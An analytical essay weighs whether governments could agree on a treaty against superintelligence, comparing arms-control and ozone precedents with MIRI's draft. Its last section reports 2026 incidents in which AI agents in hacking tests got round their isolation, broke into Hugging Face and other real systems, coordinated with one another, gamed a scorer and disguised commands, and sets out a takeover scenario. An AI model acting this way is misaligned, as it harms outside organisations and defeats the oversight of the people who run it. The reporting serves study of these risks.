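How strongly it would have to believe it can be worked out roughly. Suppose a government thinks that a superintelligence of its own would kill everyone with probability p. Call the value it puts on success G and the loss it attaches to extinction L. If nobody else is building one, a secret project is worthwhile only when

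(1 − p)G > pL, or in other words p < G/(G + L).

A government that considers extinction nine times as bad as success is good would cheat only if it put the risk of extinction below 10 per cent. If it considered extinction 99 times as bad, the threshold would be 1 per cent. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, so leaders who accepted that figure would not need unusual values to decide against cheating.

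AI companies' behaviour suggests that something is missing from this calculation. As Scher and colleagues note, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and Elon Musk of xAI has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. Both run companies developing AI. Musk has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him.

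The formula assumes that a government is safe if it abstains, but it is not safe if a rival goes ahead. It may then prefer its own attempt to the rival's, even if it thinks either could be fatal. So Scher's point explains why governments would not be tempted to cheat for gain, but a government could still be tempted to cheat out of fear. Only good verification can remove that temptation, by assuring each government that the others have stopped. The drafters acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

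### One goal, many treaties

Some people who want an AI treaty think a draft as detailed as MIRI's is premature. In their view, governments can start negotiating once they agree on what must not happen, and can leave the rules for later.

Nuclear history gives this view some support. In 1946 the United States tried to solve the whole problem at once with the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union responded by proposing a different route to the same goal, a world without nuclear weapons, and neither plan was adopted. Later agreements were piecemeal. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned nuclear tests and nuclear waste from one continent. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The NPT followed in 1968, limits on missiles and missile defences in 1972, and a convention on protecting nuclear material in 1980. Several regions also became nuclear-weapon-free zones. Nobody had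 planned these agreements as a series, but governments kept returning to the subject because almost everyone agreed that there must not be a nuclear war.

Many of these treaties also postponed difficult details or left them out. The NPT required inspections, but each country settled the specifics with the IAEA afterwards. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests because they were hard to detect. Supporters of this approach add that nobody can know what China or the United States would refuse until they bargain. A government that dislikes a proposal may still accept it in return for something else.

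The pandemic agreement shows what happens without a common goal. In 2021, during COVID-19, governments decided to negotiate it, and World Health Organization members adopted it in 2025. They had agreed that there should be a treaty but not on what it was for. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, while others cared more about supply chains, funding, animal health or climate change. The agreement consists mostly of general promises and states that countries remain in control of their own health policies.

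This example also weakens the critics' account of timing. COVID-19 had killed millions of people before the talks began, yet governments still produced a weak agreement. A demonstrated danger may be necessary for a strong treaty, as the critics think, but it is not sufficient.

Supporters believe an AI treaty would avoid the fate of the pandemic agreement because it has a clear goal, that nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe. The goal is clear enough, but the United States and China, the governments that matter most, have agreed to talk about superintelligence without adopting that goal. The argument covers how a treaty might develop once both governments want the same thing, but not how they would come to want it.

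Preventing nuclear war was also a much easier goal to agree on than preventing superintelligence would be, because the great powers could share it while keeping their weapons. Many of their strategists even thought that the weapons helped to prevent such a war. Preventing superintelligence would require the leading countries to give up trying to build it.

Nuclear arms control also took a long time. Seventeen years passed between the Baruch Plan and the test ban of 1963, and in those years the world's arsenals grew to tens of thousands of warheads. The world got through this because governments could own the weapons without using them. If building one superintelligence is fatal, as MIRI believes, there may be no chance to fix the gaps in the first treaty with a second or third.

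MIRI's position is closer to this one than its long draft suggests. Scher and colleagues expect separate agreements to cover different parts of their text, as happened with nuclear weapons. They describe a staged process that begins with measures to build confidence and transparency, partly because arms control has usually developed that way, and they want it to end with the full text. They also argue for moving through the stages quickly, because chips get harder to track as they spread around the world.

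### Non-proliferation plus norms of use

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager sort the ways of governing a dangerous technology by who enforces the rules and by whether the rules restrict its development, its spread or its use. For powerful technologies with military uses, they find only one multilateral option with a strong historical record, which they call NPT+. Under NPT+, a few states keep the technology, agree on norms for using it, stop it from spreading to other states, and compensate those states with some of its benefits. For AI, the excluded countries might use advanced systems over the internet without possessing them.

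Besides the NPT, the record they have in mind includes groups of countries that coordinate their export controls without a treaty, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the 42-member Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related technology.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation has done well because it suits the states that have to enforce it, protecting their lead instead of requiring them to give it up. Exporters can often impose it without the consent of the countries they exclude. Monitoring goods that cross borders is less intrusive than monitoring a rival's laboratories. The rewards for cheating are also smaller, since the tenth country to get the bomb changes the balance of power much less than the first.

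Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge what goes wrong. Excluded countries resent what they lose, and firms in the privileged countries want to sell to them. Great powers overlook violations by their friends. Controls tend to weaken as the danger seems to fade, as when the strict Western export controls of the Cold War gave way to the looser Wassenaar Arrangement, which they also cite as a success. They think the NPT worked because it was central to the great powers' foreign policy. Panda and LaRoche make a similar point in criticizing the nuclear analogy.

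Their main doubt about NPT+ for AI is whether the risks will level off. Once each superpower was sure it could strike back after an attack, more warheads added little. AI might reach a similar point if developers learned to make some class of systems safe and saw little benefit in going beyond it. But the club's members will keep gambling if each advance offers a large enough advantage to justify the risk.

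Suppose, for illustration, that each competitor has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year. With ten competitors, the chance of at least one catastrophe in thirty years is about 95 per cent. A non-proliferation treaty that cut the number to two would reduce that chance to about 45 per cent, which is a great improvement but still a terrible risk. If the technology became safe after five years, the total risk from two competitors would be about 10 per cent.

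For anyone who shares MIRI's fears, NPT+ restricts the wrong countries. MIRI instead proposes limiting what the leading powers themselves develop and verifying that they comply. But Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed the arms control treaties signed since 1868 and found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute.

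They overstate one part of this finding, because great powers have let rivals inspect them closely. They say that great powers have not submitted to monitoring as invasive as the IAEA's, and their list of treaties gives satellites and other remote sensing as the only means of verification for START I. But according to Scher and colleagues, START I involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could spend thirteen years at the gates of former missile factories, weighing vehicles large enough to carry a missile and sometimes x-raying them. The rest of the finding holds, because both treaties limited particular weapons and left each side with plenty of others.

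Emery-Xu and colleagues also explain why the good record of earlier treaties might not carry over to AI. Most cooperation between rivals depends on reciprocity, with each side keeping its promises because the other could retaliate later. But a single violation that led to a breakthrough in AI might make the violator so powerful that nobody could retaliate. This problem would undermine any treaty on AI, including MIRI's, and helps explain why MIRI wants the treaty's members to be able to act before a violator succeeds.

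They call NPT+ the most feasible multilateral arrangement but say it is too early to know which arrangement would work best. They recommend steps that would help in any case, such as tracking advanced chips and recording who buys them. They do not consider the lack of a precedent decisive. They argue that if AI is unlike any earlier technology, the politics around it may be unprecedented too, though they caution against counting on that.

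### Borrowing parts and ideas

The most cautious supporters treat past agreements as a source of lessons about design. In *Governing Dual-Use Technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls. They compared what each agreement was for, what powers it created, how its members governed it, and what happened when somebody failed to comply. They drew lessons about verification, the balance of power between members, incentives to join, enforcement, the conflict between transparency and security, and keeping up with a changing technology.

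MIRI's draft, which Peter Barnett also co-wrote, applies such lessons. In the November version, the head of the technical body could change the limit on training immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips, which would give other countries a reason to join. Military data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors.

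Case studies of this kind are useful to people who have already decided to write a treaty. They are little help in predicting whether governments will sign one, because they are drawn from agreements that governments did reach. A proposal that nobody adopted, such as the Baruch Plan, left no inspectors or compliance record to study.

Hatz's review makes a still more modest case, that the nuclear analogy can offer warnings, concepts and policy options even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear technology.

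This is a good reply to critics who would drop the comparison altogether. The idea of an international monopoly is an example. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, the American study behind the Baruch Plan, concluded unanimously that inspections alone could not provide security, and proposed that an international body control uranium from the mine onwards. Emery-Xu and colleagues draw on it to suggest that a single international organisation might one day control the most advanced AI. The suggestion is worth examining on its merits, even though chips differ from uranium, and fewer people would have thought of it without the nuclear case.

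Borrowed concepts need more care, because each works only if AI resembles nuclear weapons in the relevant respect. "Breakout time", for example, is the time a state would need to build a forbidden weapon after deciding to do so. Nuclear specialists can estimate it because they know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs and how quickly a plant can produce it. Scher and colleagues apply the term to superintelligence, but they also say that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities. Negotiators would still need to know the breakout time for AI, but nobody can yet put a number on it.

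Hatz argues that nuclear history is useful for thinking about AI, but this does not contradict the critics' central claim that the nuclear treaties give little reason to expect a treaty on AI in time. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, for example, can offer ideas even though nobody carried it out, but anyone estimating the chances of an AI treaty has to count it as a failure.

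## Whether agreement has ever come before the danger was shown

Critics say that governments limit a dangerous technology only after it has done visible harm. That claim can be tested against the dates of the eleven agreements in the table below, from the Hague declarations of 1899 to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Each danger is dated from the year when use, an accident or a measurement first made the harm plain. The gap is the number of calendar years from then to the agreement, and a minus sign means that the agreement came first.

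| Agreement | Danger first shown | Agreed or opened for signature | Gap in years | Did what it forbids already exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on gas shells | 1915, chlorine at Ypres | 1899 | −16 | No |
| Hague declaration on bombs from balloons | 1911, first bombing from an aeroplane | 1899 | −12 | Barely; Austria had tried it against Venice in 1849 |
| Antarctic Treaty (its nuclear articles) | 1945, Hiroshima | 1959 | 14 | No nuclear tests there |
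| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1954, fallout from an American test in the Pacific | 1963 | 9 | Yes, hundreds of tests |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1945, Hiroshima | 1967 | 22 | No nuclear weapons in orbit |
| NPT | 1945, Hiroshima | 1968 | 23 | Five states had tested the bomb; most others had no weapons |
| Seabed Treaty | 1945, Hiroshima | 1971 | 26 | No nuclear weapons on the seabed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1940, Japanese plague attacks in China | 1972 | 32 | Yes |
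| Montreal Protocol | 1985, discovery of the ozone hole | 1987 | 2 | Yes, a large industry |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1915, chlorine at Ypres | 1993 | 78 | Yes |
| Protocol on blinding lasers | No battlefield use by 1995 | 1995 | none | Prototypes |

Governments have sometimes banned a weapon before its danger was shown. They banned gas shells at The Hague before anyone had developed them, and blinding lasers in 1995 before any army had fought with them. The Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties are harder to classify. Everyone knew by then what a nuclear weapon could do, but the treaties restricted where states could put one before anyone had tested one in Antarctica, stationed one in orbit or fixed one to the ocean floor.

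When states have waited for a danger to be demonstrated, the treaty has usually come many years later. Five of the agreements (the test ban, the NPT, the biological and chemical conventions and the Montreal Protocol) dealt with something that at least some states or companies already had. For these five, the median gap between the demonstration and the treaty's opening for signature is 23 years. If AI's danger became plain to everyone this year, a treaty that took as long would open for signature in 2049.

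The gaps are rough, since each depends on which event and which treaty one picks. Governments banned the use of gas in 1925, ten years after Ypres, but didn't ban its possession until long afterward. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, rather than Hiroshima, convinced leaders of the danger, then the test ban came one year later and the NPT six years later.

### Hiroshima was not enough

Hiroshima clearly showed the danger of the atomic bomb, yet the first attempt at international control failed less than seventeen months later. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. On 14 June, the American delegate Bernard Baruch told its members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

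*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws on historians' work to trace how the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on controlling atomic weapons. They disagreed mainly about who would go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would submit to a survey of its nuclear resources at the start, while the United States could keep making bombs until a late stage. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. Five days later, Moscow proposed the opposite order. States would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

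Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, saw why Moscow would refuse. He wrote that the Soviet Union had two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue the game. In December ten members of the commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. A June 2026 forum post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, dates the plan's end later, because negotiations continued until the first Soviet test in 1949. But Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 Washington had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating only for propaganda.

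Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough to produce it. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and would not admit foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army, and they thought they had plenty of time before other countries caught up. Two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that this could happen within four years, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the uranium to do it soon. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-run negotiations would have changed the result.

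As with COVID-19 and the pandemic agreement, demonstrating the danger was not enough to bring about agreement. A demonstration can make agreement harder, because it may show that a technology is useful as well as dangerous. Hiroshima showed governments that an atomic bomb would work and could help end a war. The Soviet Union sped up its programme afterwards, and Britain restarted its own. A government will want a ban if the harm it expects from everyone having the technology outweighs the advantage it expects from having it. Hiroshima increased both the harm and the advantage that governments expected, and for Stalin it seems to have increased the expected advantage more.

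The same would be true of many possible warning shots from AI. If an AI system broke into a country's power grid by itself, some governments would conclude that nobody should build such systems, and others would conclude that they needed one.

The demonstration did turn proposals that had sounded naive into official American policy within months, an effect that supporters of an AI treaty would welcome. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was possible because the technology was new and spectacular, and because many people felt after the war that ordinary politics had failed.

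Between the Baruch Plan and the NPT, the relative strength of the two superpowers changed at least as much as their knowledge of the bomb. Hatz reports the view of Boudreaux, another scholar of the analogy, that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. This fits Zaidi and Dafoe's suggestion that a deal might have had a chance in 1946 if the two sides had been equal in both conventional and nuclear strength. If this explanation is right, the 23 years before the NPT mostly reflect the time the Soviet Union took to catch up, and are weak evidence of how long governments need to absorb a warning.

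### The ozone treaty came before the proof

The Montreal Protocol is the best case for people who think governments can act on a scientific prediction. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable chemicals that companies put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then attack the ozone that shields people from that same light:

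Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after the second step, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had yet measured any such loss, but the United States and a few other countries banned CFCs in most spray cans within a few years because the theory was alarming and other sprays were available.

An international agreement took longer. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but put no limit on any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had thinned by about a third. Nobody had predicted a hole there, and researchers disagreed about the cause, with some suspecting winds or the solar cycle.

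Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while that disagreement was still going on. Researchers were sending aircraft into the ozone hole that month, and their measurements showed that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose. They announced their first results about two weeks after the signing. A larger review in March 1988 found that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere.

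The Montreal Protocol was agreed after the damage had appeared but before its cause was proven. Governments had a theory and a measurement that the theory had not predicted, with no confirmed link between the two. They still agreed to restrict a profitable product, which is evidence against the claim that governments always wait for certainty.

Substitutes explain a good deal of the agreement on CFCs, because they meant that nobody had to give up refrigeration. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for replacement chemicals in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said that it could supply them in about five years if there was a market. New rules would create that market, and the big chemical companies were well placed to profit from it.

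The first limits were also moderate. The 1987 text required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century, so companies could start by replacing CFCs where it was easiest. Governments agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990, when they had the proof and more confidence in the substitutes.

Some uses of AI would have substitutes under a treaty. MIRI's draft would let people keep the models they already have, and a hospital that wants help reading scans does not need a superintelligence. But a government that wants superintelligence for the power it might bring over rivals has no substitute for it. The protocol also had no effect on the balance of power, so a state that complied while others cheated lost some money but did not become less safe.

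### Gas shells and balloons

In 1899, governments met at The Hague to write laws of war and signed a declaration against projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The American delegate, Admiral Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that nobody could yet show such shells to be inhumane, because they did not exist. Critics of AI treaties make much the same objection today. The United States did not sign, but the main European powers had all accepted the ban by 1907.

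The agreement lasted until the first serious war between its parties. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) describe how it broke down in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, to little effect. Germany fired 3,000 shells filled with an irritant at British troops that October and 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians in January 1915, but these attacks also failed. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers at Ypres opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops.

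France and Britain protested that this was illegal. Germany answered that the declaration covered only gas from projectiles, and it had used canisters. Scharre and Lamberth call this argument technically correct but clearly against the spirit of the ban, and they point out that Germany had already fired gas shells. Britain released chlorine itself a few months later.

Any ban written before the technology exists risks missing the form the technology later takes. The drafters in 1899 had to guess how gas would reach the enemy, and they guessed shells, so their ban did not cover canisters. Scher and colleagues avoid this mistake in Article I of their draft, which forbids superintelligence "by any means", but their limits on training runs rest on a similar guess, that superintelligence will come from a very large run.

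The gas declaration had been easy to accept when gas looked useless. Germany broke it because its commanders hoped gas would win battles, and its enemies copied them for the same reason. Better wording would not have prevented this. In the Second World War, when Europe's major powers all had gas and could retaliate, they mostly refrained from using it against each other in battle. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies in the middle of a war.

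The declaration still had some value, because later lawmakers built on it. Governments banned the use of gas again in 1925. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention went further by banning production and possession and setting up an international body to verify compliance, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. Some scholars conclude that even a failed early ban is worth having, since it gives campaigners a principle to return to. That was true of gas because the world survived the ban's failure. MIRI does not expect the world to survive such a failure with superintelligence.

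The balloon ban lapsed without a dramatic breach. Delegates in 1899 worried that balloons might drop explosives on undefended towns, and they banned the practice for five years, expecting airships to be more accurate by then. They renewed the ban in 1907, but France, Germany and Italy had by then invested in aviation and opposed it, so the renewal had little force. In 1911 an Italian pilot in Libya dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane.

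Britain, by contrast, had refused to ratify the 1899 ban, when it saw balloons as a possible advantage, but supported the renewal because aircraft might threaten its supremacy at sea. A powerful state may thus favour an early ban on a technology that would erode its lead. Supporters of an AI treaty therefore have some reason for hope if American or Chinese leaders come to think that superintelligence would reduce their power, whoever built it.

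### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and it was clear that lasers could also blind people. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. Most governments were unaware of the technology or thought it was science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross organised meetings of experts and published a pamphlet that compared blinding by laser with blinding by gas in the First World War.

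Two events in 1995 helped the campaign. Manufacturers advertised two laser weapons that could be used against people's eyes, which made it harder for governments to dismiss the danger as imaginary. The US Defense Department, which had opposed a ban, changed its position and cancelled a research programme. Governments adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995, and 110 states had joined it by July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. Scharre and Lamberth judge that the protocol has worked remarkably well so far.

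This was a pre-emptive success, and it answers one of the critics' doubts by showing that governments can act without a battlefield disaster, even on a danger that many of their officials first dismissed as science fiction.

But governments did not have to forecast much. Doctors already knew what a laser does to an eye, and the weapon was close to being on sale. The protocol bans only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept lasers for aiming, measuring distance and damaging equipment, and accidental blinding from those uses does not violate the protocol. Armies also had many other ways to stop an enemy soldier.

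Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, went to the same UN forum that had banned blinding lasers, and they also sought a ban before the weapons were in wide use. After more than a decade, they had no treaty by 2025. More was at stake than with blinding lasers, because the United States and other military powers regard autonomous weapons as important to future wars. That may not be the whole explanation, since the two campaigns differ in several ways, but neither the forum nor the timing can explain why only the laser campaign had succeeded.

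### Was the NPT pre-emptive about the spread of weapons?

The NPT was meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and in 1968 most of those countries had not built one. Governments acted on a prediction that there would otherwise be dozens of nuclear powers, without waiting for a war between new nuclear states to confirm the danger. This gives the treaty's defenders a good reply to the complaint that it came 23 years too late.

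The reply is correct, so "post-hoc" is too simple a label for the treaty. Several countries that could have built weapons promised not to, partly because they feared what would happen if their neighbours built them too. An AI treaty would need this kind of foresight.

This is only a partial precedent, though, because the prediction was about how many countries would have a familiar weapon. Nobody had to be persuaded that a nuclear bomb could explode and kill people. Scher and colleagues accept this difference, writing that the NPT contains a threat that exists, while their agreement would prevent one from existing. The closest parallel to the NPT would be an agreement made after one or two countries had built superintelligence, to keep everyone else from building it. On MIRI's assumptions, there would be no opportunity to make an agreement at that point.

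The nuclear equivalent of what MIRI wants would have been an agreement before the first bomb test in July 1945. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried for something like it when he met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and to begin talks on international control, because an arms race would follow otherwise. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking that he had made an impression, but the meeting mainly raised suspicion that he might be a security risk.

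Bohr's failure is weak evidence about AI, since he was asking leaders to reveal a secret weapon in the middle of a world war. But it is still an example of a failed attempt at agreement before the bomb's danger was shown. Another attempt failed soon afterward, and several succeeded much later.

### What the early agreements cost

Most of the early agreements that lasted required the strongest states to give up only things they did not much want. A bomb on the seabed would have been less useful than one on a submarine, which can move and hide. A bomb in orbit would have been harder to control and maintain than a missile in a silo. Antarctica was far from any likely war. Under these treaties, Washington and Moscow kept all their more useful weapons, and each gained some assurance that the other would not waste money on exotic weapons and force it to respond.

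Some of the later treaties were also easier to agree on because they required countries to give up little. The 1963 test ban still allowed underground testing. By the time of the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States had concluded that germ weapons were of little use in battle, and it had nuclear weapons to deter attack. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly violated it.

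Scharre and Lamberth's review of arms control attempts from antiquity to the present supports the idea that a weapon's military value matters more than the timing of a ban. They explain success by whether states want the limit and whether it is practical. Whether states want it depends mostly on the weapon's military value weighed against how horrible it seems. Whether it is practical depends on clear rules, the ability to comply, the ability to check on others, and the number of states that have to agree. Their explanation does not require the ban to come before or after the weapon's first use. They also cite a study by the legal scholar Sean Watts, which found that attempts to regulate new weapons have a mixed record.

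The table leaves out an early limit on something more important, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty restricted the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. Both had begun building such defences on land, but Article V also barred them from developing, testing or deploying defences based in space, which neither had. This is the best example of the two strongest states agreeing in advance not to develop a potentially decisive military technology.

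Each side gave up fairly little by making this promise in 1972, because space-based defences were far from practical and both could rely on the threat of retaliation. The promise became harder for the United States to keep in 1983, when President Reagan announced a programme to build such defences. His administration then tried to reinterpret the treaty to permit more testing. The United States stayed in the treaty until 2002, when it withdrew to build missile defences. An optimist can point out that the limit lasted thirty years, which would be a very long time for AI safety research, and that it held for nearly twenty years after one party had started to want what it forbade. A pessimist can answer that no space-based defence was ready to deploy in those years, so the treaty never had to stop a country from deploying one that worked.

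The early agreements also forbade only deliberate acts, such as firing a gas shell or putting a bomb on the ocean floor. Scher and colleagues say their agreement would have to prevent accidents as well.

### How much can eleven treaties prove?

Six of the eleven agreements were wholly or mainly pre-emptive: the two Hague declarations, the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties, and the laser protocol. Four of them have lasted, one was broken and one lapsed. If each independently had the same chance of lasting, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 22 to 96 per cent, which rules out very little.

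These agreements were not independent of one another, so there may be only three separate cases. Governments signed the two Hague declarations on the same day at the same conference. The Outer Space Treaty drew on the Antarctic Treaty, and the Seabed Treaty followed the same approach.

The cases most like AI are those in which the banned thing turned out to be valuable. In the table these are gas and aerial bombing, and both bans failed. But even if such bans had a three-in-four chance of success, two would both fail one time in sixteen. Adding the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a partial success makes the record look noticeably better, so the result depends heavily on which cases are included.

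A list of signed agreements makes early agreement look easier than it is, because it leaves out failed proposals such as Bohr's. It also leaves out technologies that governments abandoned without a treaty, and few people remember the ones abandoned before they became famous. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all considered weapons that would spread radioactive dust, and they dropped the idea even though an attempt to ban such weapons by treaty failed. Cases like this suggest that restraint is more common than the list implies, but they are not evidence that rivals can agree on it.

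Early agreements tend to require little sacrifice, and better counting would not remove this difficulty. Governments are more willing to sign and comply when no army, industry or voters support the technology. A good record for early treaties would therefore not prove that acting early works. That would require comparing early and late bans that involved similar sacrifices, but there are too few cases, and the sacrifice can change after signing, as it did with gas.

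Because nuclear history happened only once, Zaidi and Dafoe would rely less on how the Baruch negotiations ended and more on how officials reacted to information and formed their plans. Applied to the treaties here, this approach gives the critics a narrower claim than they usually make. Governments can agree before a danger has been shown, but they tend to look for a way out when they later find the forbidden technology valuable.

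Supporters can argue from the same history that delay makes a ban harder to secure. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) takes this view, urging governments and AI companies to shape the technology before today's choices limit what they can do later. The balloon ban supports this view. France, Germany and Italy accepted it in 1899 but not in 1907, even though no one had yet dropped a bomb from an aeroplane. AI today is closer to aviation in 1907 than in 1899, since the leading countries have already invested heavily in it and expect to gain from it.

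## Whether AI's danger has already been shown

In the summer of 2026, AI systems under test broke into the computers of several real organisations, and OpenAI called the most serious of these attacks a "warning shot". The attacks made it harder for critics to assume, in their objection about timing, that an AI treaty would have to come before anything had demonstrated the danger.

### The incidents of 2026

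OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. To solve each problem, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round both restrictions and on 11 July began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model.

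Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Ajeya Cotra, gives a personal account in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). In less than a week, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

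Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool an automatic scorer. The investigators found that the agents already had a trick for working out the answers to their test, and the agents' messages showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had got those answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. Early reports, such as one in July by Fortune (2026), said that the agents were looking for the answers themselves, and Cotra had assumed the same.

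The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging system. They also broke into a customer's application on another cloud platform and gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customers lost no data, and its products kept working. These accounts report no injuries or failures of public services.

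After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. It found that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations, according to *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026). Anthropic had intended the tests to use fictional targets in an isolated environment, but a mistake in the set-up let the models reach real ones. Human error therefore explains more of these breaches than of the attack on Hugging Face. But the mistake does not explain everything the three models did, because they behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real.

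The third event offered as a warning was a test result. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on the precautions a model needs. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune (September 2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

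### Is that enough of a demonstration?

A treaty signed now on how companies must contain and monitor AI agents would be post-hoc, because the July attack was an accident with a victim. Astra's rating alone would not make the treaty post-hoc, because OpenAI measured the model's capabilities rather than any harm it had done.

Some people close to these events think the danger is now plain. OpenAI writes that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". Cotra goes much further. Six months before the attack, researchers had documented single agents cheating by editing a test or finding an answer file. She feels that the attack is more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a secret operation running inside an AI company. She is not sure that anyone will get another warning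 this clear, because later agents might hide their tracks better and companies might cover up what they find.

Cotra's estimate is a personal impression, and readers questioned it. One reader listed ways AI might seize power, such as a sudden robot coup or the release of a biological agent, and doubted that most of them would be available in six months. Cotra then explained that the secret operation would come first, and that a takeover might follow later if the company handed more and more of its work to systems the agents had already compromised.

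Panda and LaRoche consider the same incidents ambiguous, remote and limited in harm. In the Foreign Affairs essay that Minval translated, they write that AI has not yet had a moment like the end of the Second World War, when fear turned into political action. Some people who dealt with the incident also describe it in milder terms. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious while mapping out what it could do.

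Cotra barely disagrees with Panda and LaRoche, writing in Foreign Affairs, about what happened. Cotra asks what the attack implies about future systems, while Panda and LaRoche ask whether it will move the public and governments to act. She could be right about the danger even if they are right about the politics. The timing argument depends on the politics, and an attack by seven hundred agents on a company that most voters have never heard of may not be enough to make a government act.

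### From a hacked company to superintelligence

The attack showed that present systems can do harm without being told to. MIRI's treaty rests on a different claim, that people could not control a superintelligence, and the attack is only indirect evidence for that.

Some of this evidence should worry people who expect to keep control. Agents took on goals from one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. According to Cotra, agents disguised commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined, appearing to run one command while running another. The agents were experimenting with ways to deceive the scorer, but human investigators read the same transcripts.

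Other evidence suggests that ordinary precautions would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for public products. In later tests, it found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure. It also has automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but had not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Some agents also refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

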